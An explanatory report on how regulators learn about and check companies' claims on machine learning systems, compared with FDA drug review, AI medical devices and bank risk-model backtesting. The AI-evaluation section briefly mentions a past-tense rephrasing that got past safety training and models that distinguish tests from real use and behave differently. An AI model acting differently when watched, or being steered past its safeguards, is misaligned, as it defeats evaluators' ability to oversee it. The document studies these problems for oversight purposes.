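# How regulators learn about machine learning systems and check what companies say about them

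## What a regulator needs to know about a machine learning system

A machine learning system is a computer program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Face recognition, modern spam filters and chatbots all work this way. Government agencies oversee such systems under consumer, privacy, financial and product-safety law, and more recently under laws specific to artificial intelligence (AI). To do so, they have to learn how the systems work and check whether what companies say about them is true.

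Companies start out knowing much more about their systems than regulators do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, a developer knows what data it used, which safety problems came up during development and how the system performed in internal tests, but much of this information stays inside the company. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence adds in its *Preliminary Report* (2026) that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, and that the companies being evaluated largely design the evaluation methods.

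### How training produces a model

The core of a machine learning system is the model, a mathematical function containing a very large number of adjustable numbers called weights. A chatbot's software turns the user's text into numbers, multiplies them by weights, and adds up the results. It repeats this through many layers to produce a score for each possible next word. Before training, the weights are random, and so is the output. During training, software gives the model an example, measures how far its output is from the right one, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It repeats this process billions of times.

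For a leading general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks), this first stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. A second stage refines the model, for example by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. The company then builds a product around the model, with a chat window, web access and perhaps a filter that blocks harmful text. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with parts like these.

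In ordinary software, an inspector can find the line of code that contains a rule such as "refuse applicants under 18". A trained model has no such line, because its code mostly describes how to multiply and add numbers. Much the same code could run a model that translates Finnish or one that writes malware, depending on the weights. A model can have billions or trillions of weights, and any one behaviour is spread across a great many of them, so researchers often cannot trace how a particular input led to a particular output. Techniques for interpreting the weights exist, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that they rest on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead.

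This limits the company as well. Developers train a model on a measurable goal, such as predicting the next word, which only partly matches what they want from it. They cannot reliably predict what else the model will do, so even a company's sincere claims about its model can be wrong.

### What a test can show, and with what access

Nobody can predict a model's behaviour by inspecting its weights, so companies and agencies give the model inputs and examine its outputs. A structured test of this kind is called an evaluation. It can cover only a small sample of the possible inputs. If a model's vocabulary has 50,000 words and word-pieces, there are about 10^94 different inputs that are twenty pieces long, and real conversations run to thousands of pieces.

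A random sample can be good evidence of how often a model fails. Suppose an agency draws 10,000 questions at random from those that real users ask, and the model gives no dangerous answer to any of them. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n tries is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/n. So the agency can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. But a service that handles a million questions a day could still give about 300 dangerous answers daily.

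The calculation also assumes that the test questions resemble the ones people ask in real use. People who want a harmful answer rephrase their request until something works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who got past safety training by putting harmful requests in the past tense. It also describes an experiment in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warm. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but they scored about the same on standard tests as more reliable models. Some models were trained on data that included the test questions. Others can distinguish a test from real use and may perform differently in each.

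How much a tester can learn depends heavily on their access to the system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as being able only to send inputs and see outputs. A black-box tester who gets a harmless answer cannot tell whether the model is harmless or a filter caught the harmful part. A company that knows the test questions can also patch the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying fault.

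White-box access lets a tester see and use all of the model's weights and internal computation. The tester can then calculate which change to an input would push the model towards a failure, instead of guessing, and can retrain the model slightly to see whether it has hidden dangerous abilities. Grey-box access falls between black-box and white-box access, and gives the tester some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each word. Companies reasonably worry that their weights could be stolen. To address this, Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the auditor can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy it.

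Their last category, "outside-the-box" access, covers everything around the model: training data, source code, documentation, the company's own test results.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires at least black-box access, partly because it shows how the actual system behaves. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view that rigorous audits need more. Casper and colleagues disagree more sharply with Google, which told EU lawmakers in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs. They call this claim unsubstantiated. Google had a point about source code in the narrow sense, since the code reveals so little of what a model has learned, but its argument doesn't show that an auditor can do without the weights or the training data.

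### Three kinds of claim

The access an agency needs depends on what the company has claimed. Companies make claims about what a system does (performance), what it does not do (absence) and the procedures they applied to it (process).

Workado, an Arizona company, advertised its tool for telling AI-written text from human writing as "98% accurate." The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, challenged this performance claim in *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* (2025). According to the complaint, students in Norway, not Workado, had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis. They had trained it on abstracts of research papers, half written by humans and half by ChatGPT. The 98% figure came from tests on academic text, but Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other plain prose, on which the company had run no tests. On non-academic text,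 the students' best overall accuracy was 74.5%, and the model caught only 53.2% of the AI-written passages.

The FTC's press release confused those last two numbers, giving 53% as the tool's "accuracy rate" on general content. Accuracy counts all correct verdicts, on human and machine text together. If the test set was half human and half machine text, and both figures come from the same run (the complaint doesn't specify either), the model must have classified about 96% of the human texts correctly. Such a tool misses a lot of AI text but seldom labels human writing as AI, so it is much less likely than a coin toss to lead to a false accusation against a student. To check a performance claim, a regulator therefore needs to test the system on material like the customers' own, with known right answers and none of it from the training data, and report each kind of error separately. Black-box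 access is often enough for such a test.

A claim that something is absent, such as "does not store personal data", is harder to check. Extracting one person's phone number would refute a broad version of that claim, but a thousand failed attempts might only mean that the testers tried the wrong prompts. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a conference paper on the technical needs of AI governance, point out that language models can reveal personal information under hostile prompting, and that outsiders without white-box access have only limited means of finding out what was in the training data. An agency would want that data, and the freedom to attack the model with full access to its weights. Even then, it could only put a bound on the risk and could not prove that the model stores no personal data.

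It would also have to settle what "store" means. The FTC faced the same problem with "bias" when it brought a case against IntelliVision, a maker of face recognition software that advertised "zero gender or racial bias". In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) supported the case but declined to define the word. He wrote that one meaning of "zero bias" is equal error rates across groups, but that others might depend on the developers' intentions or diligence. Because IntelliVision had not said which meaning it intended, he concluded that it needed evidence for every reasonable one.

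"Tested before release" is a process claim about the past, so questioning the model cannot confirm it. An agency needs records of which version the company tested and when, who ran the tests, what they found, and whether the model changed afterwards. This requires outside-the-box access and some way of knowing that the records are genuine and complete. Even a true process claim may reveal little about how well a model works. Workado could truthfully have said that the students had tested its model on large datasets, including non-academic text, without customers learning how poorly the model did on that text. The result of red-teaming, where people play the attacker and hunt for faults, depends on who is on the team, what their instructions are and how many rounds they get. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that finding no risk does not mean the risk is low.

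IntelliVision made all three kinds of claim, and the FTC's *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp* (2024) compared them with different evidence. For the claim of "one of the highest accuracy rates on the market", the agency used public test results from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement laboratory to which IntelliVision had submitted its software. The company ranked outside the top 100 on one error measure, the rate at which the software fails to match two pictures of the same person. The results also showed error rates that differed by sex and region of birth, which was relevant to the claim of "zero bias". No such test could check the process claim that the software was trained on "millions of faces". According to the complaint, the company used pictures of about 100,000 people and generated variants of them.

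### Understanding a system and checking a claim

An agency can learn about machine learning by hiring engineers, training its staff, borrowing experts from companies or universities, convening advisory panels, or asking industry. *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, von Knebel's policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, reviews the main routes and finds a weakness in each. Borrowed experts may be thinking of their next job. Public consultations favour those with the resources to write detailed submissions. "Sandboxes", where companies try out products under supervision and relaxed rules, let an agency see new technology early, but the agency may end up favouring the participants and may lose what it learned when the scheme closes. Four of the 52 members of the EU's expert group on AI ethics were ethicists, and critics blamed industry's influence in the group for the removal of proposed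 "red lines" on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens.

Validation, unlike understanding, means checking a claim against evidence that the company making it does not control. A good engineer who was told that Workado's detector had been trained on research abstracts would have understood enough to guess that it would do worse on marketing copy. Finding out how much worse required test results, which the Norwegian students had put online. If they had kept the results private, the agency would have had to run its own test or order someone to hand over the data.

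A regulator can also hire technical experts before it gets its enforcement powers. Reuel and colleagues mention that the European Commission's AI Office looked for technical expertise in its first hiring round in 2024. The Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act were due to begin only on 2 August 2026, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think tank's commentary on the scientific report of the same name.

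The law can also make companies responsible for supporting their claims. In the Workado case, the FTC did not have to show that the 98% claim was false, because it was also unlawful for the company to make the claim without already having adequate support. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) describes the settlement, which requires evidence "sufficient in quantity, quality, and timeliness" for any future claim about how well the company's detectors work. Workado must keep that evidence and post a description of it online within a day of making the claim. This spares the agency much testing, but someone still has to be able to judge the quality of the evidence.

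### Regulatory capture

An agency that depends on companies for its knowledge risks regulatory capture, which von Knebel defines as the process by which special interests shape state action to serve private rather than public goals. The familiar forms involve campaign money and jobs for former officials. In the informational form, which requires no bribery, companies overwhelm an agency with complex material or share only a selection of what they have, and the agency bases its decisions on what they supplied. Expertise alone is a weak defence against selective disclosure, because even a first-rate statistician who sees only the favourable studies can reach the wrong conclusion from correct calculations.

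The Boeing 737 MAX, which regulators around the world grounded in 2019 after two fatal crashes, shows how hard it can be to tell regulatory capture from a lack of understanding. Engineers at the US Federal Aviation Administration did not fully understand the risks of MCAS, the flight-control software implicated in the crashes. Reuel and colleagues say this is why MCAS was wrongly classified as low-risk and escaped closer scrutiny. Von Knebel instead blames Boeing's successful lobbying for the right to certify its own work. The first explanation suggests that the agency needed better engineers, but if von Knebel is right, better engineers might still have seen only what Boeing showed them. Reuel and colleagues also list industry pressure and scarce resources among the causes, so the case doesn't show which explanation is right.

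### The case for tools and staff

Reuel and colleagues argue that AI governance needs both technical tools and technical people. They read laws and policy documents from the EU, the US and China, listed the technical capabilities each one assumes, and compared these with the state of research. Many of those capabilities did not exist. For instance, governments wanted developers to report large training runs but had no way to verify whether one was under way, and they required evaluations for risks that no evaluation yet covered. The paper argues that technical people are needed to inform priorities, turn those priorities into requirements that someone can check, and enforce the requirements. It also argues that companies are more likely to comply when they expect the agency to notice if they don't.

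The first half of this is well supported, at least for the documents they examined in 2024. The second half is more of an inference. Reuel and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence on how prepared governments are, and a list of missing tools cannot show that an agency with more engineers makes better decisions. The FTC cases suggest that an agency can sometimes manage with modest resources if it has a public test and a law that makes the advertiser produce its evidence. But those cases involved narrow products with agreed measures of error, and nobody has an equivalent of the NIST face recognition tests for everything a chatbot might do.

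Regulators in older fields have faced versions of the same problem for decades. Drug regulators re-analyse companies' trial data, bank supervisors compare risk models' predictions with the losses that followed, and telecoms authorities measure networks in the field and inspect code. For AI, the evidence comes from documents and model access that companies can be legally required to provide, controlled tests of single-task systems, government laboratories' tests of general-purpose models, and private audits. Official mistakes also provide evidence, including a disputed statement on whether language models store personal data and several definitions, thresholds and standards that failed technically. Other evidence comes from surveys and counts of regulators' staff, pay and budgets.

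## Re-analysing the company's own data: drug regulation

Drug companies design, run and pay for most of the trials of their own products. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a medicine can go on sale, seldom runs trials itself, but it controls the rules for them. It requires the company to specify its methods before a trial begins, then collects the results for each patient and repeats the analysis.

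### How the FDA gained access to the data

Before 1938, an American company could sell a new medicine without showing anyone that it was safe. In 1937 a Tennessee firm dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent, and the syrup killed more than 100 people. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required companies to send the FDA evidence of safety before they sold a new drug. If the agency did not object within the time allowed, normally 60 days, the company could sell the drug.

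Congress tightened drug regulation in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, most of them outside the United States. Companies now had to show through "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that a drug was effective as well as safe, and wait for the FDA's approval before selling it. They also had to notify the agency before testing a new drug on people, so it knew about each trial before anyone knew the result.

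The 1962 law also covered drugs that the FDA had approved since 1938 on safety evidence alone. There were thousands of these, far more than the agency's staff could assess, so in 1966 it hired the National Academy of Sciences. The Academy's panels of outside specialists rated each claim made for each drug, and the FDA later judged more than a thousand of the drugs ineffective. Manufacturers fought some of these decisions in court. In 1970 the agency set criteria for a well-controlled trial, including a comparison group, a way of assigning patients that limits bias, and a suitable statistical analysis. It needed its own statisticians to apply such rules, and they now work on each major application alongside doctors, chemists and pharmacologists.

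The agency set up a regular programme of trial-site inspections in 1977. It also kept using outside specialists through standing advisory committees that discuss difficult applications in public and vote on them. It doesn't have to follow their advice but usually does.

All this took time. According to the Harvard Gazette, the FDA approved most new medicines within a few months around 1958, but reviews slowed as the agency added requirements. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average review took 33 months by 1991. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies began to pay a fee with each application, and in return the agency promised to decide most applications by a deadline.

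### How a review works

A review starts with the trial's protocol, a written plan that specifies the primary outcome (the one measurement that will decide whether the drug worked) and the statistical test. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) explains that companies must register with the FDA every trial they intend to use to support an application, and that each protocol must set out in advance exactly how they will collect and analyse the data.

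Naming the primary outcome in advance matters because a company that measures enough outcomes will probably find one that looks good by chance. Suppose a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to work on any single measurement. If a company takes ten independent measurements, the chance that at least one looks favourable is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. A company that can choose its primary outcome after seeing the results can therefore report a success from a failed trial without falsifying any data. If the protocol has already named the outcome, the chance is only 5%.

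When the trial is over, the company reports the results using the planned methods and gives the raw data to the FDA, whose statisticians run the analysis again. A table of averages would let reviewers check only the arithmetic, but a record for each patient also lets them see who dropped out and when, move the cut-off date, or put back patients whom the company excluded.

Re-analysing data doesn't help if the patients never existed, so inspectors visit trial sites and compare the submitted data with medical records. In a large safety study of the antibiotic Ketek, they found fraud at the site that had enrolled the most patients, and the doctor who ran it later went to prison. But the FDA didn't tell its advisory committee about the problems with the data. According to the Pink Sheet's *Contentious Ketek correspondence*, officials later said they had been protecting an ongoing investigation.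 They also said they hadn't relied on the study to approve the drug, and had reviewed it only for findings that would count against the drug. David Ross, a former FDA reviewer, alleged that his colleagues on the Ketek review had come under internal pressure to change their conclusions.

### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

Turner, a psychiatrist and former FDA medical reviewer, saw that the agency's files could show what medical journals left out. He and his colleagues used the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004 to list every short-term, placebo-controlled trial of the approved doses. They found 74 trials with 12,564 patients, then searched for the matching journal articles and wrote to the manufacturers when they couldn't find one.

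The FDA had judged 38 of the 74 trials (51%) positive, and journals published 37 of them. The agency had judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of those, 22 were never published in a journal, 11 were published in a form that, in the researchers' opinion, made them look positive, and only three were published with results that matched the FDA's judgement. A doctor who read every published trial would have found 51, of which 48 (94%) appeared successful.

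The 11 misleading articles show why the protocol matters. Each reported a trial in which the drug had failed on the primary outcome, and put a favourable result in that outcome's place. Nine of the articles left out the failed outcome altogether.

The selection also made the drugs look more effective. The study measured each drug's effect as the difference between drug and placebo divided by the spread of patients' scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The average effect was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data, so the published figure was about a third too high. All 12 drugs still beat placebo when the researchers pooled every trial. The count of missing trials is probably a little high, because the study ignored articles that reported several trials together. The researchers also couldn't tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing results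 or journals had rejected them.

The FDA had a complete list of the trials and knew what each one had set out to measure. This explains most of the gap the study found, though the study is often taken as evidence for re-analysis. The agency had the right answer, but most doctors didn't. For the eight older drugs, the researchers used paper copies of reviews that colleagues had obtained through freedom-of-information requests.

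Publication has since improved. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the exercise with 30 trials of four newer drugs. The share of negative trials that journals reported accurately had risen from 11% to 47%, and the exaggeration of the effect had halved, from 0.10 to 0.05. In between, journals and Congress had brought in rules on registering trials and reporting their results. But the newer group had only 15 negative trials, so one company's behaviour makes a large difference. Five of the 15 were trials of vilazodone, and journals published none of them, although they published both of the drug's positive trials.

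### Celebrex and the missing six months

The painkiller Celebrex (celecoxib) went on sale with the standard warning that drugs of its class can cause ulcers and bleeding in the stomach. Its manufacturer, G.D. Searle, believed that Celebrex was gentler on the stomach than older painkillers and wanted the FDA to change the warning. In June 2000 the company submitted the results of the Celecoxib Long-term Arthritis Safety Study (CLASS), in a document of more than 24,000 pages.

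CLASS combined two trials, one comparing Celebrex with ibuprofen and the other comparing it with diclofenac, another common painkiller. Nearly 8,000 patients took at least one dose. The primary outcome was a serious complication in the upper gut, meaning bleeding, a perforation or a blockage. *Are selective COX 2 inhibitors superior to traditional non steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs?* (Jüni, Rutjes and Dieppe, 2002) found that the plans allowed for up to 15 months of follow-up in one trial and 12 in the other. Under the protocol, the company could claim a difference only if Celebrex did significantly better both in the combined comparison with the two older drugs and in the separate comparison with each.

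The article that appeared in the medical journal *JAMA* in September 2000 presented CLASS as one trial, reported the first six months, and added ulcers that caused symptoms but no complication. On that basis it concluded that Celebrex caused fewer ulcers and complications combined. In the same month, the FDA's medical officer finished his own assessment. Witter (2000), in *Medical Officer Review*, set out the serious complications for both periods:

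| Drug | Patients | Complications in first six months | Complications in whole study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrex | 3,987 | 11 (0.28%) | 17 (0.43%) |
| Diclofenac | 1,996 | 9 (0.45%) | 10 (0.50%) |
| Ibuprofen | 1,985 | 11 (0.55%) | 11 (0.55%) |

After the first six months, six more complications occurred among patients on Celebrex, one among those on diclofenac and none among those on ibuprofen. If Celebrex were no safer than the older drugs, a gap as large as the one at six months would arise by chance about 9% of the time. For the whole study, the figure is 45%. Both are above the usual 5% threshold, so CLASS had failed by its own protocol even at six months. The favourable conclusion in *JAMA* depended on the added ulcers.

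Searle argued for stopping the analysis at six months because later results could make the older drugs look safer than they were. Stomach pain is often an early sign of a serious ulcer, and it also makes people leave a trial, so more of the vulnerable patients might already have dropped out of the groups on older drugs. The argument is reasonable, and some of the data fit it, since 27% of diclofenac patients left because of side effects, compared with 23% on Celebrex. Witter tested it further using data on individual risk factors such as age and past ulcers. At each level of risk, patients on Celebrex were more likely to leave than those on diclofenac, the opposite of what Searle suggested, but less likely to leave than those on ibuprofen. He saw no consistent pattern. Jüni and colleagues add that withdrawals rose gradually, with no jump at six months that would justify a cut-off there.

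Witter also compared the company's account of individual cases with the forms that the trial doctors had filled in. The plan excluded complications that began in the first two days of treatment, since the drug was unlikely to have caused them. The company excluded a 72-year-old woman on Celebrex because it said her bleeding began on day two. The form showed that she first noticed it on day nine, and someone had typed in a note that it was "believed" to have started a week earlier. Witter thought her exclusion arguably went against the spirit of the rule. Her case wouldn't have changed the overall result, but the Celebrex group had only 17 complications, so a few more cases like hers could have changed it, and no summary table would have revealed them.

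He found that Celebrex had not proved safer on the primary outcome at any point. It did better than ibuprofen if one counted milder ulcers or looked only at patients who weren't taking aspirin, but nobody had planned the aspirin comparison in advance. It never did significantly better than diclofenac. On heart attacks and strokes, he found no sign of a large harm but wrote that the data could not exclude a smaller one, a limit that re-analysis could not overcome because it came from the size of the trial.

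In February 2001 the FDA's advisers found that Celebrex had "no meaningful safety advantage", as California Healthline's *FDA Advisory Panel Upholds Ulcer Warning Label for Celebrex* reports. The agency also put its full review online. The Therapeutics Letter, a bulletin for doctors, had already summarised the *JAMA* article and then had to publish a second issue with a different interpretation.

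When Jüni and colleagues asked 58 doctors at a workshop in December 2001, most didn't know that the published results were seriously biased. Jüni and colleagues also report that buyers ordered about 30,000 reprints of the *JAMA* article, and that sales of the drug rose from $2.6 billion in 2000 to $3.1 billion in 2001. The FDA eventually revised the label, and Pharmacia and Pfizer, which were by then selling the drug, announced that the new text "reaffirms" its safety for the stomach and heart.

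Searle included the later months in its submission to the FDA, because the protocol required them and the agency would have noticed if they were missing. The company gave a more favourable account to journal readers, who had no way to tell if data had been left out.

### Fees and deadlines

Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) reports critics' claim that the 1992 law made the FDA financially dependent on the companies it judges. This dependence is less direct than a private auditor's, because a company can choose and replace its auditor but can't seek US approval for a drug from another agency. But the FDA negotiates its performance goals, including review deadlines, with the industry before Congress renews the fees every five years. From 1997 the target was ten months for a standard review and six for a priority one.

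Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, studied the effect of the deadlines with the medical researchers Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn. They suspected that a reviewer with unanswered questions and a week left would tend to approve the drug. In 2008 they reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved just before a deadline more often had serious safety problems later.

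The FDA said it couldn't reproduce the numbers. Carpenter accepted that the data contained mistakes but said the agency's own records had errors too, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Fierce Healthcare's *Revised study still finds FDA approval rush may cause harm* reports that in the corrected version, 15% of the 88 drugs approved close to a deadline between 1993 and 2005 had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of 226 others.

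The threefold difference is based on only about 13 problem drugs in one group and 11 in the other. If wrong dates had put four of these drugs in the wrong group, the correct rates would be about 11% and 7%. The two sides disagreed about those dates. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that an FDA official said the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, whereas Carpenter's revised figures show only 28% approved then.

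Better dates alone wouldn't show whether deadlines cause harm, because reviewers take longer over a drug with worrying results. Such a drug is more likely to reach the deadline, and it may well cause more harm whenever they approve it. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, used a richer dataset and again found that decisions pile up before deadlines and that time pressure is associated with worse safety outcomes. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, replied that this study also contained data errors and left out other factors that could explain the link. The evidence that decisions pile up before deadlines is fairly secure, but it is still unclear whether the deadlines caused the harm.

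Defenders of the fees point out that the FDA used the money to hire more reviewers and clear a backlog. By 2001 the average review had fallen to 19 months. A sick patient also benefits from getting an effective drug a year earlier, which a count of safety problems leaves out. Carpenter and his co-authors didn't dispute the value of the staff. They argued, in a passage quoted by Psychiatric Times, that "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines" would keep reviews just as efficient without the added risk. Their evidence, even if one accepts all of it, counts against the deadlines. It doesn't test whether an agency funded by fees is more lenient than one funded by taxes, because the fees and the deadlines were introduced together.

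### AI-enabled medical devices

The FDA also regulates medical devices, and it has authorised more than a thousand that use machine learning. Most are programs that analyse medical images, for instance to flag a possible stroke on a brain scan. Few go through anything like a drug review. The usual route, called 510(k), requires a company to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market.

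The typical evidence is a test on stored scans. The company collects images from several hospitals, has specialists mark the correct answers, runs its model, and reports how many cases the model caught and how many false alarms it raised. The FDA reads the report and asks questions, but it doesn't normally run the model itself.

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) reviewed the public summaries for 903 devices. Only 505 described a study of clinical performance, and 218 stated that there had been none. Just 12 of the studies assigned patients at random. Fewer than a third gave separate results for men and women, so a doctor often couldn't tell whether a device worked equally well for both. The summaries are shorter than the files the FDA sees, so the agency may have had better evidence than it published. But the recalls give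 some reason for concern. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) found that companies had recalled 60 of 950 devices, and that about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Most of the recalled devices had no reported clinical testing.

Frequent updates are also difficult to regulate. A company can retrain its model on new scans every month, but a new FDA submission for each version would take longer than a month. In December 2022 Congress gave the agency explicit power to approve a "predetermined change control plan", and the FDA published final guidance on these plans for AI devices two years later. In the plan, the company describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what result the new version must achieve. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can release the updates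 it covers without a new submission.

Such a plan resembles a trial protocol, because it fixes the test and the pass mark before anyone knows the result. But the FDA receives the data from a drug trial and decides whether the drug passed, whereas under a change plan the company decides and keeps the records in case an inspector asks for them.

The FDA has also begun to set standards for AI that companies use to produce evidence about drugs. A draft guidance of January 2025 sets out seven steps for judging whether a model is credible enough for a particular job. How much evidence a company needs depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how bad a mistake would be. The company needs much stronger evidence if a model alone determines which trial patients can go home without monitoring for a life-threatening side effect than if doctors also check every patient. In the draft, the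 FDA asks companies to discuss their plan with the agency early, but the companies carry out the tests themselves.

Some parts of drug review would transfer easily to these devices. The FDA could ask for the model's output and the correct answer for every scan, and recalculate the error rates for any group of patients. Inspectors could check that the scans came from real patients and that the specialists had marked them without seeing the model's answers.

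The complete list of trials is harder to reproduce for machine learning. The FDA knows about drug trials because a company can't lawfully give an unapproved drug to people without telling the agency. A developer can run a model on stored scans a thousand times without anyone else knowing. Agreeing a protocol with the FDA doesn't fully solve this, because the company may already have tried the model on the same scans and adjusted it until it passed. To rule that out, someone else would have to keep the test scans and replace them as repeated testing made them less useful.

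Long follow-up has no good counterpart for machine learning either. Patients in CLASS took the same drug in the twelfth month as in the first, and that drug was also the one on sale afterwards. If a company updates its model every month, a year-long study measures a mixture of twelve models, which may all be out of use by the time the results arrive. Even a model that never changes can perform worse when a hospital buys a new scanner or starts to treat different patients. A regulator can't detect that before the device goes on sale, so it would need results from hospitals for as long as they use the device.

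## Comparing predictions with outcomes: bank risk models

A bank that trades shares, bonds and currencies learns at the end of each working day how much it has made or lost. The evening before, its risk model predicted how much it could plausibly lose. Since the late 1990s, supervisors have required banks that use such models to compare the prediction with the result, a check called backtesting, and to hold more capital if the model is wrong too often.

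### Why supervisors accept banks' own models

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its shareholders, not from depositors or lenders. Losses use it up first, so a bank with more capital can lose more before it fails. Shareholders usually want the bank to have less capital, since they can then earn the same profit on a smaller investment. Depositors have little reason to object if the government insures their money. Regulators therefore set a minimum.

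In 1988 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of supervisors from the main financial centres, agreed the first international minimum for bank capital. The rule sorted loans into broad groups. A bank had to hold $8 of capital for every $100 it lent to an ordinary company, whether that company was thriving or close to bankruptcy. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) explains that because riskier borrowers pay higher interest, a bank could earn more on the same capital by choosing the riskiest borrowers in each group.

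Fixed charges suited trading even less, because positions can offset each other. A bank that owns a million barrels of oil and has agreed to sell a million barrels at a fixed price loses nothing if the price falls. By the mid-1990s the largest banks had models that accounted for such offsets across thousands of positions. In 1996 the Committee decided to let banks use these models to calculate how much capital they needed for trading, if their national supervisor approved.

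The models produce a figure called value-at-risk (VaR), a loss that the bank should exceed on only a stated share of days. If a bank's one-day VaR at 99% is $10 million, its model predicts a loss of more than $10 million on one trading day in a hundred. Banks commonly calculate VaR by taking their current positions, working out what those would have gained or lost on each of the last 500 trading days, and picking the fifth-largest loss. VaR doesn't measure how far a loss could exceed it, so a portfolio that would lose $11 million on that one day in a hundred can have the same VaR as one that would lose $11 billion.

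Under the 1996 rules, a bank had to hold capital for trading of roughly three times its ten-day VaR. A bank with a one-day VaR of $10 million had a ten-day VaR of about $32 million (multiplying by the square root of ten, which assumes that each day's result is independent of the last), so it needed about $95 million of capital. A model that gave a VaR 10% lower would have reduced that requirement by $9.5 million without the bank selling anything.

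### The 250-day test

The Basle Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) set out a check on this temptation. Every quarter, the bank counts what the Committee called "exceptions", the days in the past year (about 250 trading days) on which it lost more than its VaR. A correct 99% model should have an average of 2.5 exceptions a year, and the chance of exactly k exceptions is C(250, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250−k), where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250.

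With up to four exceptions, the bank is in the green zone and the multiplier stays at 3. Five to nine exceptions put it in the yellow zone, where the multiplier rises to 3.4 for five and then in steps to 3.85 for nine. The burden of proof is on the bank, which can avoid the increase by proving that its model is sound. Ten or more exceptions put the bank in the red zone, where the multiplier rises to 4 and the supervisor accepts almost no excuses.

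The Committee published the odds for a correct model and for several faulty ones. "Coverage" is the share of days on which the loss really stays within the VaR:

| True coverage | Expected exceptions | Chance of green | Chance of yellow | Chance of red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (correct) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 96% | 10 | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
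| 95% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A correct model has five or more exceptions, and so leaves the green zone, in about 11% of years. A model with 98% coverage instead of 99% produces twice as many exceptions as it should, yet it stays green in about 44% of years. No cut-off avoids both errors. If the yellow zone began at seven exceptions, false alarms would fall to 1.4%, but the 98% model would pass 76% of the time. This is why the Committee chose three zones over a single pass mark. It also wrote that green results carry "only a small chance" of accepting an inaccurate model. Its figures support this for coverage of 97% or lower, but not for 98%.

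How much this matters depends on the size of the error in dollars. If daily results follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), a model with 98% coverage gives a VaR about 12% too low, and one with 97% coverage about 19% too low. A supervisor might tolerate the smaller error because the rules multiply VaR by three. More data would help detect it. With 1,000 trading days and a cut-off set in the same way, the 98% model would stay green only about 10% of the time. But collecting that much data takes four years, and a bank may have rebuilt its model by then.

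The penalties are also too small to remove the benefit of understating risk. Across the possible counts in the table, the expected multiplier is about 3.05 for a correct model and 3.32 for one with 98% coverage. That increase doesn't fully offset a VaR that is 12% too low, so the bank with the faulty model holds about 4% less capital on average. With 95% coverage it holds about 9% less, even though it usually falls in the red zone, because the multiplier is capped at 4. The main deterrent has to be the supervisor's power to investigate the model or forbid its use.

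The outcome is also hard to define. VaR assumes that the bank keeps the evening's positions unchanged until the next evening, but the bank's actual profit or loss also includes fees and the results of trades made during the day. Losses on those trades can cause an exception even when the model is sound, and steady fees can hide losses that a faulty model failed to predict. The Committee urged banks to compare VaR with both their actual profit or loss and the profit or loss that the unchanged positions would have produced.

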